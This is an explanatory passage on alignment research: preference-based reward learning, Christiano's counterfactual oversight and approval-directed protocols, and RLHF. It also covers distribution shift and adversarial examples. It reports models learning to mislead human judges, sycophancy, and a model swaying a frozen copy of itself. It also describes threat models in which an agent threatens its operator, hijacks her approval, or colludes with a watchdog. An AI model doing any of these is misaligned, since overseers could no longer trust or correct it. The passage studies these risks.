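where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ measures how noisy the expert's answers are. A difference of one $\sigma$ gives 84%. The curve has nearly the same shape as the logistic one, but this method infers the target policy itself and never learns a reward. It can therefore learn a policy that nobody has demonstrated, but it has no reason to look for a better one.

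Wilson and colleagues compared asking random questions with two methods of choosing them. The first method draws two policies that both fit the answers so far and asks about a situation in which they would behave differently. The second considers many possible questions and picks the one whose answer should change the program's estimates the most, which takes about ten times as much computation. On Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen by the second method worked as well as more than 500 random ones, because random questions often produced two clips that looked the same. Careful selection hardly helped on two of the other three tasks, including balancing a bicycle, where the researchers had already excluded starting positions from which the bicycle was bound to fall.

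### A robot that asked for ratings

A comparison provides at most one bit of information. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) cited a review which found that people judging a single quality can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits, enough to distinguish about 3 to 15 levels. They therefore went back to numerical ratings and used a model that allows for inconsistency.

Their program describes each attempt by a few features $o$. It predicts the rating with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also provides a standard deviation $\sigma(o)$, which is larger for attempts unlike those the expert has rated. After each round of practice, the program picks the attempt that seems most promising, for example the one most likely to beat the best so far. If the expert has already rated that attempt, the program asks nothing. Otherwise it asks only if

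$$\frac{\sigma(o)}{\sqrt{\beta}} > \lambda$$

where $\sqrt\beta$ is the typical noise in the expert's ratings and $\lambda$ is a threshold that the researchers set. If her ratings of the same grasp vary by about 100 points and $\lambda = 3$, the program asks when its prediction is uncertain by more than 300 points. Below that, it relies on its own prediction.

Daniel and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with a five-fingered hand. The robot had to pick up a small cardboard box weighted with metal bars. It had no camera and calculated only the forces at its fingertips. A person rated grasps from −1,000 to 1,000 when asked. In each of three trials, the robot made 150 attempts and learned to lift the box without tilting it. It requested 6 ratings in the first trial, 12 in the second and 27 in the third.

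The third trial needed more ratings because a joint in the robot's thumb broke after about 80 attempts. The old grasp stopped working, the robot's new attempts produced unfamiliar forces, and the program requested more ratings until it had learned a different grasp. This result is encouraging because nobody had planned for the break.

The researchers also wrote a reward by hand, using the same fingertip forces. With that reward, the robot learned to pick up the box but not to keep it level. They then had the robot learn to grasp a wooden pestle, using the reward learned from the six ratings in the first trial. It succeeded without any new ratings, though the researchers ran this test only once.

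That reward still depended on the fingertip forces. If two grasps produce the same forces and only one keeps the object level, the model must score them the same. Its uncertainty would also be the same for both, so the difference wouldn't trigger a request for a human rating. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015) later proposed another rule for choosing which attempts to have rated, but no such rule can detect a difference that the features leave out.

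### Easy tasks and reliable judges

The numbers of judgements are remarkably small, but the tasks were small too, and a program often played the part of the expert.

| Method | What the judge supplies | What the program learns | Judgements needed | Task | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, Knox and Stone | "Good" or "bad" key presses | The signal each action would receive | Not counted; most trainers stopped within five games | Tetris | 9 people |
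| Preference-based policy learning, Akrour and colleagues | A ranking of each new run against earlier ones | A score for whole runs | 39 demonstrations | Simulated maze | Program |
| APRIL, Akrour and colleagues | Whether a new run beats the best so far | A score for whole runs | About 15 | Mountain Car and simulated cancer treatment | Program |
| Trajectory queries, Wilson and colleagues | Which of two clips is closer to the target | The target policy | About 50 | Mountain Car | Program |
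| Active reward learning, Daniel and colleagues | A number, when asked | A reward based on fingertip forces | 6, 12 and 27 | Grasping a box with a real robot | A person |

A programmed expert makes experiments easy to repeat, but its preferences come from a formula. In the cancer task, it preferred whichever treatment left the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months. The experiment therefore shows that APRIL can score well on a known formula after a few comparisons, but not that comparisons can convey something nobody knows how to write down. Even the Tetris trainers had instructions to maximize the number of lines, which a computer can count. The grasping experiment is better evidence, because the robot learned to keep the box level from a person's ratings after failing to learn it from the handwritten reward.

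*Interactive Robot Education*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, allowed for experts who make mistakes or lose interest, and *Programming by Feedback* (2014) included an estimate of the user's competence. As in inverse reinforcement learning, these adjustments help with occasional errors but not with systematic ones, such as a doctor consistently underrating a side effect that appears after the first year.

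These learners could do little to mislead the people judging them. A Tetris agent can only place pieces on a board that the trainer sees in full. Its linear model also can't represent ways of fooling a person, which Yudkowsky had worried about in 2013. A chatbot trained on human ratings has far more opportunity to mislead, because it can write a wrong answer that sounds convincing.

In 2017, researchers extended learning from comparisons of short clips to deep neural networks, and companies now use related methods to train chatbots. Knox and Stone had left harder tasks for future work, in which the trainer cannot see some of the agent's behaviour or its results arrive too late for her to judge them.

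## Supervising a learner with rare human judgements

The Tetris trainers could watch every move because their agents needed only a few games. Deep networks need far more practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained each Atari agent for 50 million steps. At 15 steps per second, that is more than 900 hours of play, which would take a person over five months to watch at 40 hours a week.

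In *Supervising AI Growth* (Davey 2016), Christiano said that a person could spend several hours analysing a decision that a machine made in one second. Davey compared this to an amateur chess player who can't understand a stronger player's move in a few minutes but could consider every alternative in a few hours.

Developers who can't get enough careful human judgements will train on something easier to collect, such as a survey or a score. This matters for alignment because a crude score can reward the wrong behaviour, as in the example of the dirt-dumping robot. Christiano wanted to make careful judgement practical by using it very rarely.

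### Asking a person once in 100,000 decisions

Christiano described the basic idea, which he called counterfactual oversight, in *Human in counterfactual loop*, on Arbital. Each time a machine has to make a decision, there is a small probability, say 0.001%, that it asks a person for her judgement. Whether or not it asks, the machine predicts what she would say if asked, and acts on that prediction.

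A machine that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day. It would ask roughly nine questions a day, and one overseer could spend most of an hour on each. She can also answer long after the machine has acted. Christiano noted that this leaves time for a group of people to answer, or in the extreme case a whole democracy.

Rare checks often fail to deter people. If inspectors check 1% of train passengers and the fine is £50, a passenger who cares only about money will dodge a £3 fare, because the expected fine is 50p. A learner under counterfactual oversight, by contrast, trains only on the decisions that someone scored, so it gains nothing from an unreviewed decision, however that decision turns out. Its best policy is the one that scores highest when someone reviews its decisions, whether they review 1% of them or 0.001%, although it will improve more slowly with fewer reviews.

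The argument fails if the learner can tell which decisions people will review. If people reviewed decisions only on weekdays, training would not penalize bad decisions the learner made at weekends.

Random reviews also fix a weakness of ordinary supervised learning, in which engineers label the examples before anyone uses the system. By the time people use it, the examples may be out of date, or they may contain a coincidence like the weather in the tank photographs. Christiano pointed out in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also on Arbital, that if people label a random sample of the cases that come up in use, and the learner can't predict which cases will be sampled, the training data can't differ noticeably from the rest. Sunny photographs, for example, would appear in the sample as often as they do in use.

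He thought a less demanding method would be enough for most projects, but the guarantee changed his mind about a more theoretical question. He had expected that involving people in training could only give a powerful AI extra information about a goal defined in another way. He now thought that human reviews might be part of the definition of good behaviour.

All of this depends on how well the machine predicts the overseer. Christiano argued that if the predictor is very good, any failure is either a rare prediction error or a mistake the overseer would have made too. A weak predictor will make errors she would have caught. To test the AI in some cases, he suggested recording the circumstances of a decision, having people deliberate about it at length, and checking whether the AI or a person deciding on the spot came closer to their conclusion.

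*AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for Christiano's project on supervising a learner with rare human judgements. The project summary mentions the danger of wrong predictions and a harder problem, that the operator may have to oversee matters too complex for her to reason about unaided.

### How much 100 scores reveal

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and a person scores a random 1% of them from −1 to 1. That gives about 100 scores. Their average is an estimate of how well the agent does in general, with a standard error of

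$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.1$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, which can't exceed 1 on this scale. Scoring all 10,000 actions would reduce the standard error to at most 0.01. The table adds two quantities, assuming each review takes half an hour and ten of the 10,000 actions are disastrous.

| Share reviewed | Scores | Standard error, at most | Reviewing time | Chance of reviewing at least one disastrous action |
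|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.1 | 50 hours | About 10% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.03 | 500 hours | About 65% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.01 | 5,000 hours | 100% |

Doing a hundred times as much reviewing makes the average only ten times as precise, so rare reviews are a very efficient way to measure typical performance. But they are poorly suited to finding rare disasters, and the guarantee about training data doesn't help, because it ensures only that disasters are equally rare in both sets of data. Christiano accepted that for some problems even a few failures are too many.

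### The protocol of 2015

Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a procedure for training an approval-directed agent like Arthur with real reviews. In the simplest version, the learner takes most actions without review and sends a few to a human operator, who scores them from −1 to 1. Training on these scores pushes the learner towards the actions the operator would score highest if she reviewed them.

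The full version has two learners, A and B. A proposes actions and B looks for faults in them.

1. A proposes an action. With 99% probability the system simply takes it.
2. Otherwise, the system asks B whether to challenge the action. If B doesn't, the system takes the action and B gets a payoff of 0.
3. If B does challenge it, the system calls the operator.
4. She investigates, with help from as many AI assistants as she wants.
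5. She gives A a payoff of 1 or −1 depending on whether the action seems like a good proposal, and gives B a payoff of 1 or −1 depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system discards the action and asks A for a new one.

B's payoffs make it selective. If B thinks the operator will agree with a challenge with probability $p$, it can expect a payoff of

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

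Challenging an action is better than staying silent only when $p$, the probability that the operator will find the challenge appropriate, is above one half, so B should call her only in those cases. This saves her a lot of time, because she never sees the actions that B considers fine.

It also loses some advantages of random reviews. If B misses a fault, the operator never hears about it, A gets no score and B gets 0, so neither learner gets any signal of the mistake. The operator's scores also no longer come from a random sample, so their average is a poor measure of A's typical performance. Sending her a few unchallenged actions as well would remedy this with little extra effort.

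The assistants in step 4 are approval-directed agents too, and they follow the same six steps, except that every action they propose goes to B, which can challenge any of them. Each challenge requires another review by the operator. Suppose her assistants take 100 actions during a review and B challenges 0.5% of them. Each review then leads to half a further review on average, for a total of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$ reviews. If B challenges 2%, each review leads to two more on average, and the expected number of reviews grows without limit. The scheme is therefore practical only if the assistants are already reliable.

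An earlier version also had a "watchdog", a slightly less intelligent program called C that would filter anything from A or B before the operator read it. Presumably C's limits were meant to make it easier to trust. Christiano dropped the filter because A and B might implicitly communicate with C, so nobody could conclude much from C's limited intelligence. He wrote that B or another agent might as well do the filtering in that case, and that the failure might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

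The concern was reasonable. The watchdog seemed sensible, but it failed because of how the programs might affect each other, which is hard to see by examining them one at a time.

### Getting more from each label

Even rare human judgements take a lot of work to provide if a learner needs thousands of them in total. In *Efficient feedback*, on Arbital, Christiano explained that ordinary labels take less work because they can be reused. Engineers can train any number of classifiers on the same labeled photographs. But if they train a question-answering system by scoring its answers, the scores apply only to those answers, and a new system will give different ones.

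He still preferred scores to a database of model answers. A system that copies human answers won't learn to admit ignorance about common-sense facts, because people know those facts and never need to. It also won't learn to use stiff, mechanical language when that would be its clearest way to explain something.

In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees the true reward in only a small share of episodes (complete attempts at a task) but must do well in all of them. There are several ways to achieve this.

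One approach is active learning, in which the program chooses which cases to ask about, as the grasping robot's program did. Christiano gave Davey the example of a phone that interrupts a call to announce a calendar event. The phone has never done anything similar and can't determine whether the interruption was good, so it sends a transcript to an evaluator, who asks the owner how he felt about it.

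Choosing questions well can greatly reduce how many a learner needs to ask. Suppose the phone ranks events by importance from 1 to 1,000, and its owner wants to hear only about those above some level. If the phone asks about an event ranked 500, then one ranked 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and so on, each answer halves the possibilities, and ten are enough to find the exact level. With random questions, it would probably need hundreds.

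In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a later MIRI agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) warned that existing guarantees for active learning, in which the learner chooses what to ask about, usually assumed either a very simple set of hypotheses or test cases drawn independently from a distribution already available to the learner. More simply, a learner that is confident but wrong won't ask for a judgement, so the questions it chooses work best alongside some chosen at random.

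Another way is to use a cheaper signal that roughly agrees with the human scores. Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict the operator's ratings, then using its predictions to train the main system. To see how much this can save, suppose the evaluator scores all 10,000 actions, and the person scores 100 of them. Averaging the evaluator's scores and correcting for its average error on those 100 gives

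$$\text{estimate} = \text{mean of 10,000 evaluator scores} + \text{mean of 100 differences (human} - \text{evaluator)}$$

If the differences between the person's scores and the evaluator's have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.03. Reaching that precision without the evaluator would take about 1,000 human scores. But once the main system trains on the evaluator's scores, it will tend to find actions that the evaluator overrates. The differences then grow, so the person has to keep scoring new actions for as long as training continues.

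The evaluator could also compare answers instead of scoring them. Comparisons still work when people's standards rise, which Christiano saw as an advantage here, as with the Tetris trainers.

Unlabeled episodes also help. A robot that stacks boxes 10,000 times learns how boxes slide and fall, whether or not anyone scores the attempts. It needs human scores only to learn which results people want, and it can learn some of that from other information. In Christiano's example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" will expect the speaker to object to any plan that involves dropping them. A capable system could therefore need very few scores, but only if it understands people well enough to make such inferences.

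### What the operator must be able to judge

Christiano set a demanding standard for approval-directed agents. If people can automate a task with a given amount of resources, such an agent should be able to do it with not much more, in a way the operator would be happy with. For example, if an AI could design a rocket to make more paperclips, people should be able to get a rocket from it without unwelcome side effects. He thought meeting this standard depended on three requirements.

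Explicability means that an AI can explain why an action is good nearly as well as it can choose the action. This is hard even for simple systems. Engineers can train a drone by rewarding it for flying well, but training it to explain to a person why it changed a motor's speed is much harder. The agenda by Taylor and colleagues includes a closely related problem, "informed oversight", which is how to train a system to act in ways that help its overseer assess it accurately.

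Efficacy means that the operator, with her assistants, can judge an explanation as if she were as clever as they are. She has to use the assistants well, because nobody else will correct her if she doesn't. The requirement is trivial when results are quick and easy to see, since she can let the AI try and then look. It matters when results take years to appear, or when she can't tell whether an action succeeded or failed.

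Soundness means that A can't earn good scores by undermining the evaluation. A plan would break this requirement if it did nothing useful but was impossible to criticize, or if it distorted the operator's judgement as soon as she read it. Christiano divided such attacks into those she can recover from and those she can't. If A lies to her, B or an assistant can point out the lie. If A threatens her, or takes over her computer so that she registers approval without hearing from B, the protocol gives her no way to recover.

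Christiano's main defence was experience, since people will have dealt with many slightly weaker systems before A and seen what those systems try. He was unsure how well this would work once the systems were much more intelligent than their users. Yudkowsky's 2013 warning about the ways to fool people applies fully here. B would be little help if it had to be cleverer than A to explain a trick, but a challenger often has the easier job, because one clear flaw is enough to reject a plan.

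### Stronger overseers in steps

In February 2016 Christiano proposed ALBA, a fuller scheme that tries to build stronger overseers in steps. Davey described the general approach that autumn. People first train a modest system, System 1. This system then helps them evaluate a more capable System 2, which helps them evaluate System 3, and so on, with people doing a smaller part of the work each time.

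System 1 is weaker than System 2 but may still be able to supervise it, just as the amateur chess player can understand a better player's move if she has a few hours. System 1 can process a lot of information quickly, so it may be able to do enough work to check a single decision by System 2.

This is plausible when careful work can be split into pieces that System 1 understands, but less so when the decision depends on an insight that System 1 wouldn't have however long it worked. Christiano had written in *Concrete approval-directed agents* that, as far as he knew, nobody had studied this kind of bootstrapping. He also worried that the systems might drift away from human values in the process. Davey compared the result to a large organization whose work is too complex for any one member to understand, and which may end up pursuing goals that people wouldn't like.

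### An hour of human time

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues tested a much simpler scheme. They trained two neural networks at once, one as the agent's policy and the other to predict rewards. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which she preferred, that they were equally good, or that she couldn't compare them. The reward network learned from her answers while the policy learned to maximize the predicted reward.

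If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips, the model gives the probability that she prefers the first as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = 0.9 \times \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} + 0.05$$

The fraction is the logistic formula from the earlier preference experiments. The other numbers allow for a 10% chance that she answers at random. Without them, a single slip on an obvious pair could distort the rewards badly. If $R_1$ is 10 points higher, the plain formula gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 in 22,000, and training would change the rewards a lot to make that answer more likely. The adjusted formula gives the wrong answer a probability of about 5%.

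| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but the agent never got past the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated hopping robot | 900 | The robot flips, lands upright and repeats |
| Running on one leg, simulated robot | 800 | The robot moves forward on one leg |
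| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | The car stays almost level for much of the time, but changes of background confuse it |

The claim that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience follows from the Atari figure. Each clip had 25 steps, so 5,500 pairs of clips cover 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of 50 million. Contractors usually answered in three to five seconds. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. At that point, using fewer labels wouldn't save much money.

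The backflip is the most impressive result because it isn't clear how anyone would write a reward for it by hand. It took less than an hour of human time, but the researchers, who knew exactly how the system worked, did the labeling themselves, while contractors labeled the standard tasks.

One of the failures supports Christiano's case for continuing to review a system in use. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward network learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this. The program also trained several reward networks and chose the pairs on which their predictions differed most for people to compare, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing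 pairs at random.

The 2017 system also left out most of the protocol's intended safeguards. It had no challenger and no assistants, and a person who spends four seconds on a clip isn't giving her considered judgement. Arthur had no reason to take over Hugh's panel because he didn't count future ratings. The new agents lacked that protection because their policy added up predicted rewards over time, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. This did no harm in Pong, where there is no panel to take over, so the experiments provide evidence about how much human feedback is needed but very little about manipulation.

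### Judges who approve wrong answers

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed extending the approach to complex and general tasks by learning a reward function from interaction with the user and optimizing it. Companies now train chatbots with a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

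People can easily judge a backflip from a clip, but an answer can look right and be wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied this problem with a question-answering task and a programming task. After RLHF, people approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were not necessarily more correct. People also made more mistakes in evaluating them, and in particular accepted many more wrong answers as right.

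A hypothetical example shows how approval can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and judges approve 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, or 65% of all answers. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that judges approve 70% of them, overall approval rises to 80%, although still only half of the answers are correct. The share of approved answers that are correct falls from 69% to 56%. A company that tracked only approval would think the model had improved.

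On the question-answering task, the judges also accepted more wrong arguments with 100% confidence. On the programming task, the increase was mostly in wrong programs that they accepted with 75% confidence. This matters for any plan that relies on people asking for help when they feel unsure, because someone who is certain of a wrong answer won't ask.

The experiment also included models trained on a better reward, which misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the other models had learned to exploit errors in their training reward. The result is encouraging for tasks where a better reward exists, such as writing programs that someone can test thoroughly. But for advice on a medical decision or an economic policy, human judgement may be the best reward available.

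Sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells people what they want to hear, can arise in the same way. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, agreement earns a higher reward whether or not the raters are right. Adding more raters won't fix this if most share the preference, because the error is systematic, like Alice's weakness for donuts.

AI assistants might catch what people miss, as Christiano hoped, but they can also be fooled. In the loan experiment with MONA in 2025, a model learned to sway a frozen copy of itself through the tone of its summaries. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 are more encouraging about what a careful overseer can find. Some of the model's cheating was in its intermediate submissions, which a person rating only the finished work would not have seen.

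## Distribution shift and unknown unknowns as safety problems

Random human reviews keep a learner's training data up to date, but the corrections arrive only after the system has met a new situation. The first time a cleaning robot rolls onto carpet, it has to act on what it learned from tiles. Researchers call a difference between the conditions of training and use a distribution shift. Yudkowsky worried in 2013 about an extreme case, a "context change" in which the system becomes superintelligent, but much smaller changes can make a model fail even after it has passed all its tests.

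### What a test score leaves out

Suppose an engineer trains her tile classifier on photographs taken by day and by night. It misjudges 3% of the day photographs and 23% of the night ones. If 90% of her test photographs come from the daytime, her test error is

$$0.9 \times 3\% + 0.1 \times 23\% = 5\%$$

If owners run the robot at night half the time, the error in use is 13%, even though the classifier and the tiles are the same. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs $x$ arrive in different proportions but the right label for each input stays the same.

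Under covariate shift the engineer can correct her estimate without collecting new labels, provided she knows how common each kind of input is before and after:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\text{error}] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} \times \text{error}\right]$$

Each night photograph now counts $0.5/0.1 = 5$ times and each day photograph about 0.56 times, which gives 13%. She can also use these weights in training, which helps most when the model is too simple to fit every condition at once, just as a straight line can closely follow only one part of a curve.

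If she has no night photographs, the formula divides by zero, and no weighting of the day photographs will show how well the classifier works in the dark. The formula also fails if the correct labels change, for example because a new owner wants the robot to leave her children's chalk drawings alone.

### The Ben-David bound

A more general guarantee, named after the computer scientist Shai Ben-David, covers changes in the labels too. For a model $h$,

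$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + D + \lambda$$

The first term on the right is the model's error in the old conditions, which a test can estimate. $D$ is a distance between the old and new conditions. Any two models that the training method could have produced may disagree more often in one set of conditions than in the other, and $D$ is the largest such difference over all pairs. $\lambda$, the best joint error, is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single model can achieve.

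The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the model with the lowest joint error. In the new conditions, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most $D$ more often than in the old conditions, where they disagreed only when at least one was wrong. Adding these error rates and $D$ gives the bound.

With an old error of 5%, a distance of 40% and a joint error of 6%, the bound is 51%. For a choice between "dirty" and "clean", that is higher than the 50% error expected from tossing a coin. Flexible models raise the bound further. If the training method could produce two networks that agree on every day photograph and disagree on every night one, a move from day to night has $D = 100\%$. The bound is then at least 100%, which is true of any model and therefore uninformative. Larger training sets leave fewer conditions uncovered, but the larger models trained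 on them can also disagree in more ways.

The joint error is also a problem, because estimating it requires labels from the new conditions, and an engineer who has those labels can measure her model's error directly. If she doesn't know what the new conditions will be, she can't estimate $D$ either.

The bound is more useful as an explanation. If $\lambda$ is large, no model of that kind does well in both settings, however it is trained. If $\lambda$ is small, such a model exists, but the old data may not be enough to identify it.

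### Steinhardt's four defects

In June 2015, Steinhardt argued in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* that machine learning did not yet offer even the level of safety people expect from ordinary engineering. He attributed this to four properties of trained models, which he thought few of his colleagues would dispute.

Nobody can easily tell how a trained model with hundreds of thousands of parameters reaches a prediction. Engineers usually look for the inputs that most influenced each mistake, which takes a lot of work even for a narrow system.

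Machine learning systems are also monolithic, with no parts that an engineer can change separately. Steinhardt borrowed the phrase "Changing Anything Changes Everything" from a 2014 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues on technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in software create later. Dividing the work among several smaller models can make this problem worse. Suppose one model reads temperatures two degrees too high, and a second model, trained on its output, has learned to subtract two. If an engineer fixes the first model, the second will still subtract two, and its results will be wrong.

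His evidence that models are fragile came from Hal Daumé and Daniel Marcu. Their classifier, which recognized named entities such as people and places in text, had an error rate of 8% on one dataset and 42% on another that looked similar. By the Ben-David bound, the distance and the joint error must have added up to at least 34 percentage points, but nobody would have guessed that from reading the two datasets.

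Finally, engineers understand models poorly, in that they have few practical ways to tell when a model trained in one situation will work in another. This may be the most serious of the four. A weak bridge with a known weight limit is still useful, because people can keep lorries off it. Nobody could have identified the limits of Daumé and Marcu's classifier in this way before trying it on the second dataset.

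Steinhardt thought that highly capable AI would need more than the care that goes into building a bridge. A bridge has to do only a few things, such as stay up, and whether it does them depends largely on properties like tensile strength. An AI system would act in a far more open-ended domain, and its abilities might change too quickly for trial and error. He proposed five directions for research.

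| Direction | Aim | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Value learning | Learn goals from data instead of coding them by hand | Inverse reinforcement learning was still immature, and he wanted other frameworks as well |
| Weakly supervised learning | Recover something that nobody can label directly from indirect evidence | People are often wrong about their own values, and their actions don't match their ideals |
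| Formal specification and verification | State requirements precisely and prove that a system meets them | It isn't clear how to state formally that a program transcribes speech well |
| Transparency | Make the reasons for decisions visible | Hard for systems that decide through long chains of computation |
| Strategic assessment | Study particular risks, such as cyber-attacks and unemployment, and look for others | Some of the work needs economists, policy experts and security experts |

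None of the five directly addresses distribution shift, although two of the four defects concern it. Verification comes closest. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* explains that a verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\varphi$, then the behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". But a shift can make $\varphi$ false, and then the theorem no longer guarantees $\psi$.

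The requirements that people could prove in 2015 were also very basic. In *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Steinhardt gave the examples of proving that a number stays within a range and that a program can't read forbidden information. Attackers could get around even these guarantees through "side channels", such as the time a computation takes.

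One reader of Steinhardt's essay doubted that transparency was achievable for vision. Earlier programs had tried to model objects, light and cameras explicitly, and opaque networks had far outperformed them, partly by learning shortcuts such as distinctive textures. A network that recognizes leopards by their spots will do well on most photographs but mistake a leopard-print sofa for a leopard. If the network's performance depends on such shortcuts, a transparent version may perform worse.

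### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network misclassify an ordinary photograph by changing it in ways people could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network $f$ answer $l$:

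$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values between black (0) and white (1). Solving this exactly is too hard, so their program minimized

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l)$$

The first term penalizes large changes to the image, and the second is high until the network classifies the image as $l$. The program searches for a value of $c$ that gives a small change that still produces that label. The search adjusts the image and keeps the network's parameters fixed, the reverse of ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on fixed images.

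"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported that small changes to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that this worked for every image and network tested. AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, classified a set of altered photographs as ostriches. The average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in a normal digital image.

Random changes were far less harmful than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. An engineer who tested the network only with random noise would conclude that it was robust.

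Szegedy and colleagues also reported that the same altered image often fools other networks, even ones trained on different data. In their tests on digits, though, examples made for a small network fooled a larger one only 6.6% of the time, and examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Still, stronger random noise fooled neither, so the two networks did share some weaknesses.

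A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Earlier guesses had blamed the complicated, nonlinear shape of deep networks. They argued that networks are too linear. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a change $\eta$ in the input changes the output by

$$w^\top(x + \eta) - w^\top x = w^\top \eta$$

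An attacker who may change each of $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$ has the largest effect by pushing every input in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have average size $m$, this moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. For an image of a digit with 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and changes of 0.01, each pixel contributes only 0.001, but together they add up to 0.784. If the signs of the changes were random, most would cancel, and the typical total would be about $0.001 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.028$, which is 28 times smaller. This ratio grows with the number of pixels.

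The explanation gave them a much quicker attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the training loss for parameters $\theta$, input $x$ and correct label $y$. Its gradient with respect to $x$ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss. Calculating the gradient once gives the direction for every pixel, so no search is needed.

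The same method suggests a defence called adversarial training, in which half of the loss comes from ordinary examples and half from examples that the attack produces against the current version of the network. The table gives results for handwritten digits, where the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25. People can see a change of that size but can still read the digits.

| Model | Training | Attacked digits misclassified | Average confidence when wrong |
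|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow linear classifier | Ordinary | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, a kind of neural network | Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network | With random noise, two versions | 86.2% and 90.4% | 97.3% and 97.8% |
| Maxout network | Adversarial | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on normal digits, reducing the original maxout network's error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%. But the network still misclassified more than one in six attacked digits. The test also used the same attack as the training, and a defence against one attack may do little against another.

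Goodfellow and colleagues compared trained classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that looks convincing from the usual viewpoint. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reported no consensus on what causes this weakness or how to fix it, and described adversarial training as the most prominent defence. One hypothesis it discusses is that networks rely on features that predict the label in the training data but are brittle and mean nothing to people. If so, more data of the same kind would only reinforce the network's reliance on those features. The problem persists, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the same puzzle of two pictures that look identical to a person but get different answers from a network.

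### Situations missing from the model

Engineers who know that a system will operate at night can collect photographs taken in the dark. They can't prepare this way for unknown unknowns, which are situations that the designers didn't foresee and the system's model doesn't include, so nobody assigned them any uncertainty.

Suppose the cleaning robot finds a puddle and its model allows for only two liquids, water and milk, which it considers equally likely. The puddle is clear. The robot expects water to look clear 99% of the time and milk 1% of the time, so Bayes' rule makes it 99% sure that the puddle is water. It is this confident only because its model leaves out bleach, which is what the puddle actually is. Bleach started with a probability of zero, so no amount of evidence can raise it.

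One remedy is to add "something else" to the list, with a probability of 1%. A clear puddle won't change that much. But suppose the puddle fizzes when the robot sprays it, which the model expects one time in 10,000 for water or milk and one time in 20 for "something else". Then

$$P(\text{something else} \mid \text{fizzing}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.05}{0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.99 \times 0.0001} \approx 83\%$$

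The robot can now stop and call its owner. The weak point is the figure of one in 20, because somebody had to decide how often unforeseen liquids fizz, which is hard to do without knowing what those liquids are.

Other remedies help a system either detect trouble or cope with it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research roadmap that Steinhardt co-wrote, lists these as separate problems, called "monitoring" and "robustness".

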